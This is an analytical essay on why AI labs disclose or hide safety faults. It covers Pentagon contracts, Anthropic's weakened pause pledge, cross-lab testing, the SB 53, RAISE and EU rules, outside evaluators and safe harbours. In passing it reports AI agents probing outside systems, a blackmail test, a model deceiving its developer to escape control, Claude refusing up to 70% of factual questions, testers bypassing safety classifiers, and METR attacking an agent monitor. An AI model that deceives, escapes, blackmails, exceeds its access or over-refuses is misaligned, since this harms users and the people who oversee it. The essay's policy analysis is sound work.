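| Cost | Running long, difficult tests on every internal model | Report after major updates, or every 90 days |
| Reputation | A model that works with little human oversight | Publish only a summary |

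The last compromise is the weakest because, as Charnock and colleagues concede, a summary may soften the public's reaction, but regulators who see the details may still find them worrying. A lab that fears embarrassment or punishment therefore has reason to hide the details from regulators as well as the public, while one that fears competitors should be happy to share them with regulators.

By that test, most American labs were not hiding much from the government in 2026. Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* reports that in June OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing unreleased models with the government, and that Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to provide early access. Meta was the only major developer without such an arrangement, and it said it hoped to sign an agreement soon. Officials could learn about faults that the public never heard about,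 which reduces the risk of a surprise for the government but does not help customers.

Protecting trade secrets best explains Google DeepMind's restrictions on publishing. According to the *Financial Times*, it introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI in 2025 and required researchers to persuade several colleagues before publishing. A six-month delay could help Google stay ahead of OpenAI, but it would do little to prevent embarrassment, because an unflattering result about Gemini would still embarrass the company afterwards unless it had replaced the model by then.

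### The Pentagon's other suppliers

Anthropic's rivals responded to its dispute with the Pentagon mainly by signing contracts. xAI agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes a few days before Pete Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the night of 27 February, hours after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

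Sam Altman said OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon included two principles: a ban on domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force. These sound much like the two restrictions Anthropic had refused to drop. But the agreement allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", and relied on existing law, OpenAI's safety systems and its control of the cloud service to prevent abuse. Critics said existing law still permitted a lot of surveillance. OpenAI then added wording that forbade intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

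Google followed in April with its own military contract. The commentator thezvi wrote in *AI #166* that the contract accepted all lawful use with no real exceptions, and that Google had also agreed to change or remove safety barriers on request. He thought this far worse than OpenAI's deal because Google had signed without a deadline or pressure. His summary is hostile and the contract is not public, so the actual wording may be less sweeping. If he is right about the barriers, outsiders will learn little from Google's system cards about the version of Gemini the military uses, because the published tests describe a model with its safeguards in place.

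These contracts are good evidence that the Pentagon was punishing a supplier for the contract terms it sought, not for publishing safety research. OpenAI also publishes system cards and had reported deceptive behaviour by its own models before it signed, yet the Pentagon still hired it. Tone may also have mattered, since OpenAI presented its limits as something the Pentagon already accepted.

OpenAI did not try to profit from the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk itself. Altman publicly opposed the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the terms OpenAI had received. Microsoft, which sells a great deal to the Pentagon, filed a brief in California supporting Anthropic. Both companies had selfish reasons to object, because if the government can exclude one supplier over a contract term, it can exclude others. No company seems to have turned down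 Pentagon business in solidarity.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic weakened its best-known commitment on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth met Dario Amodei. Earlier versions of its safety framework committed the company to stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Under the new version, according to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

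Anthropic blamed competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while others went ahead. The company also said that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

Despite the timing, I doubt that Anthropic was trying to placate the Pentagon. Hegseth wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and a promise to pause training did not conflict with that. Anthropic also refused the contract two days later. The broader political climate may still have mattered, since a company can more easily keep a pledge to pause alone when governments seem likely to make its rivals pause too.

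The same rewrite committed Anthropic to publish more, including regular reports on the risks of its models and a public plan for improving its safeguards. The company had therefore replaced part of its promise to act with a promise to publish information. A lab that thought disclosure was the main thing hurting it would do the reverse, but critics can fairly complain that publishing information is much easier than pausing.

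Labs can still pause without having promised to. OpenAI twice suspended some of its training in 2026 after its agents attacked or probed outside systems, and Anthropic delayed its next model that autumn. But each company chose when to stop and resume, and a company under more financial pressure might choose differently.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's public models for safety, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results on 27 August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions but also got more wrong.

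Anthropic and OpenAI's joint publication let readers compare the companies' faults, as did Anthropic's study of 16 models. Publishing jointly also makes it harder for a company to leave out an embarrassing result, because its rival has a copy. The two companies published together despite a commercial dispute. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

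Anthropic described the exercise as a pilot. It has since tested competitors' models on its own, most recently in the July 2026 study of six developers. These studies still let readers compare companies, but rivals have less reason to accept the results because Anthropic alone chose the tests.

OpenAI moved further towards disclosure in 2026. It published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and gave outside investigators enough information to write their own. On 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. After Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

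By the end of November, Anthropic had hired Accenture as one of its evaluators. It is not yet clear from the contract that the evaluators can see what they need or will publish findings the company dislikes. OpenAI does not seem to have named its evaluators. An unflattering report from an embedded evaluator would be the first real evidence that either company's promise is serious.

Greg Brockman's political donations also raise doubts about how far OpenAI's leaders welcome particular laws. Brockman, the company's president, is a major donor to a political fund that spent heavily against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's frontier AI law. Thezvi calls it OpenAI's own fund. A company can honestly prefer one national rule to fifty state rules, but OpenAI also benefits from asking for a law that Congress may never pass while its president helps fund opposition to the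 sponsor of an enacted state law.

Google, too, asked for more oversight, proposing government-supervised audits of frontier models in late June while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline, Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Anthropic's experience evidently did not convince Google that a company must avoid supporting regulation.

### What the laws require

Laws can make disclosure less damaging to a company by requiring every large lab to publish the same kind of document. A customer who reads about a fault in one lab's document can then check the others, and a company can truthfully say that the law required it to publish. How well this works depends on what the law covers and whether it requires companies to test as well as report.

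California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They must report serious incidents to the state privately, along with regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

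SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework but does not specify which tests to run, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. The law's definition of a critical safety incident also excludes the kind of finding that most embarrassed Anthropic. A model that deceives its developer to escape control can count as an incident, but only outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The blackmail test was such an evaluation, so a lab that got the same result today would not have to report it as an incident and could decide how much of it to describe.

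That exception is partly sensible, because if every deception in a test counted as an incident, a lab could avoid incidents by not testing. But it leaves most publication about deception voluntary, so labs still have the old incentives to keep quiet about it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet. After amendments, it resembles the Californian law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

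The European Union does more than California to make companies look for faults in their models, but less to make them publish. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to try to make them misbehave. Developers that sign the code of practice, which explains how to comply, must send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, including how they have used it themselves. They usually need outside evaluators too. Most of that material stays confidential, and the public gets a summary only where the code requires one.

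| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models that sign it |
| What the public sees | Safety framework and a report with each model | Much the same | Summaries where necessary |
| What only officials see | Incidents and internal-use summaries | Incidents | Full framework, model reports and incidents |
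| Does it require testing? | Only what the developer promises | Only what the developer promises | Yes |

Even the European duty to test is vague. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the code calls for "state of the art" risk-modelling methods without defining them, and that experts have not agreed on a definition either. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear reactor might fail before they build it, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI model. Regulators may therefore struggle to judge whether a company tested properly, and a lab that wants to avoid bad news can pick a respectable but lenient method.

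Early compliance in California has been patchy but better than nothing. xAI, which clearly lagged behind in 2025, now has a framework and has published several cards. The law probably helped, since xAI was one of the companies it was bound to affect, but customers or the SpaceX share sale might also have pushed xAI to act. If Grok 4.5 really came out without a report, the state would have good reason to ask why.

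In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under California's SB 53. It said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act alone for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. California does not seem to have fined anyone over the matter.

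Cases like this give developers a reason to write weaker promises. Breaking a voluntary commitment used to bring only embarrassment, but under SB 53 it can also be illegal. The Future of Life Institute found four companies weakening their commitments about six months after the law took effect. Legal risk could help explain this, but the companies had plenty of other reasons. The fine is also too small to explain much by itself, since the maximum of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its July run rate.

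The European evidence is weaker than it appears. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code scored slightly higher for transparency than those that had not. But the code is very unlikely to have caused the difference, because the researchers collected the first round of information for their index in May and June 2025, before the EU published the final code in July. More open companies were probably more willing to sign, and most of the signatories' advantage came from documents such as usage policies rather than disclosures about risk.

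### Letting others publish

A lab can also avoid the awkwardness of announcing its own faults by letting an outsider do it. METR, an independent evaluator, has done this for Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR also used internal documents and questioned staff to review Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work.

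Government testers have had similar access. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American officials unreleased versions of the classifiers that guard their models. The testers found ways to bypass the safeguards completely, and the companies used the results to strengthen them. This lets a lab fix a fault before the public reads about it, and share-price studies suggest an announcement does the least damage when the fault has already been fixed.

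Outsiders are more believable only if they stay independent. Hashim worries that AI companies are hiring away the people best placed to criticise them, and notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in economics or philosophy. Dean Ball, who had criticised both Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 and the government's order against it, joined OpenAI that June. Kevin Klyman, one of four authors credited with equal contributions to the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores. The team says he had no further part in the project, but the problem will keep recurring because the field is small.

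Another way to reduce the harm disclosure does to a company is to agree in advance on how to rate the severity of a fault. Software companies use a common scoring system for security flaws, and researchers have begun to adapt it for AI. *The AI Landscape* (aicentral, 2026) reports that after the Fable 5 order, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to propose a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round a model's safeguards. Officials and Anthropic had disagreed about severity in June. A score would not have settled whether a small bypass was likely to lead to a larger one, but it might have shown the treasury secretary that Amazon's finding was small.

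Safe harbour rules limit the consequences for people who report a problem. The best-developed proposals for AI protect outside researchers. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that companies should promise not to sue people or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. The transparency index now covers whether companies have published such a policy. Protecting outsiders makes hidden faults more likely to come out, which also gives labs a stronger reason to publish first.

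A safe harbour for the labs themselves would reduce the harm they suffer from reporting honestly. American aviation has had one for decades. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and promptly reports it to a programme run by NASA can usually escape a penalty from the aviation regulator. If exposure would do a lab 10 units of harm and publishing would do 6, the lab should publish only when the chance of exposure is above 60%. A safe harbour that cut the harm from publishing to 3 would lower that threshold to 30%.

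California's SB 53 gives AI companies some protection when they report safety incidents. The state exempts these reports from public records requests, and from 2027 it is due to publish an anonymized summary each year. Readers would learn what is going wrong across the industry, but not which company to blame. That would spare a lab bad publicity, but it would also deny customers the information they most want. The attorney general can still act on what a company reports, so a lab's lawyers may tell it to say as little as it can.

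A safe harbour could not have protected Anthropic from its worst losses. The Pentagon excluded the company over a contract, and the Commerce Department acted on a tip from Amazon. Neither needed a published test result. Safe-harbour rules would help most in lawsuits and dealings with regulators, where a lab's own words can become evidence against it.
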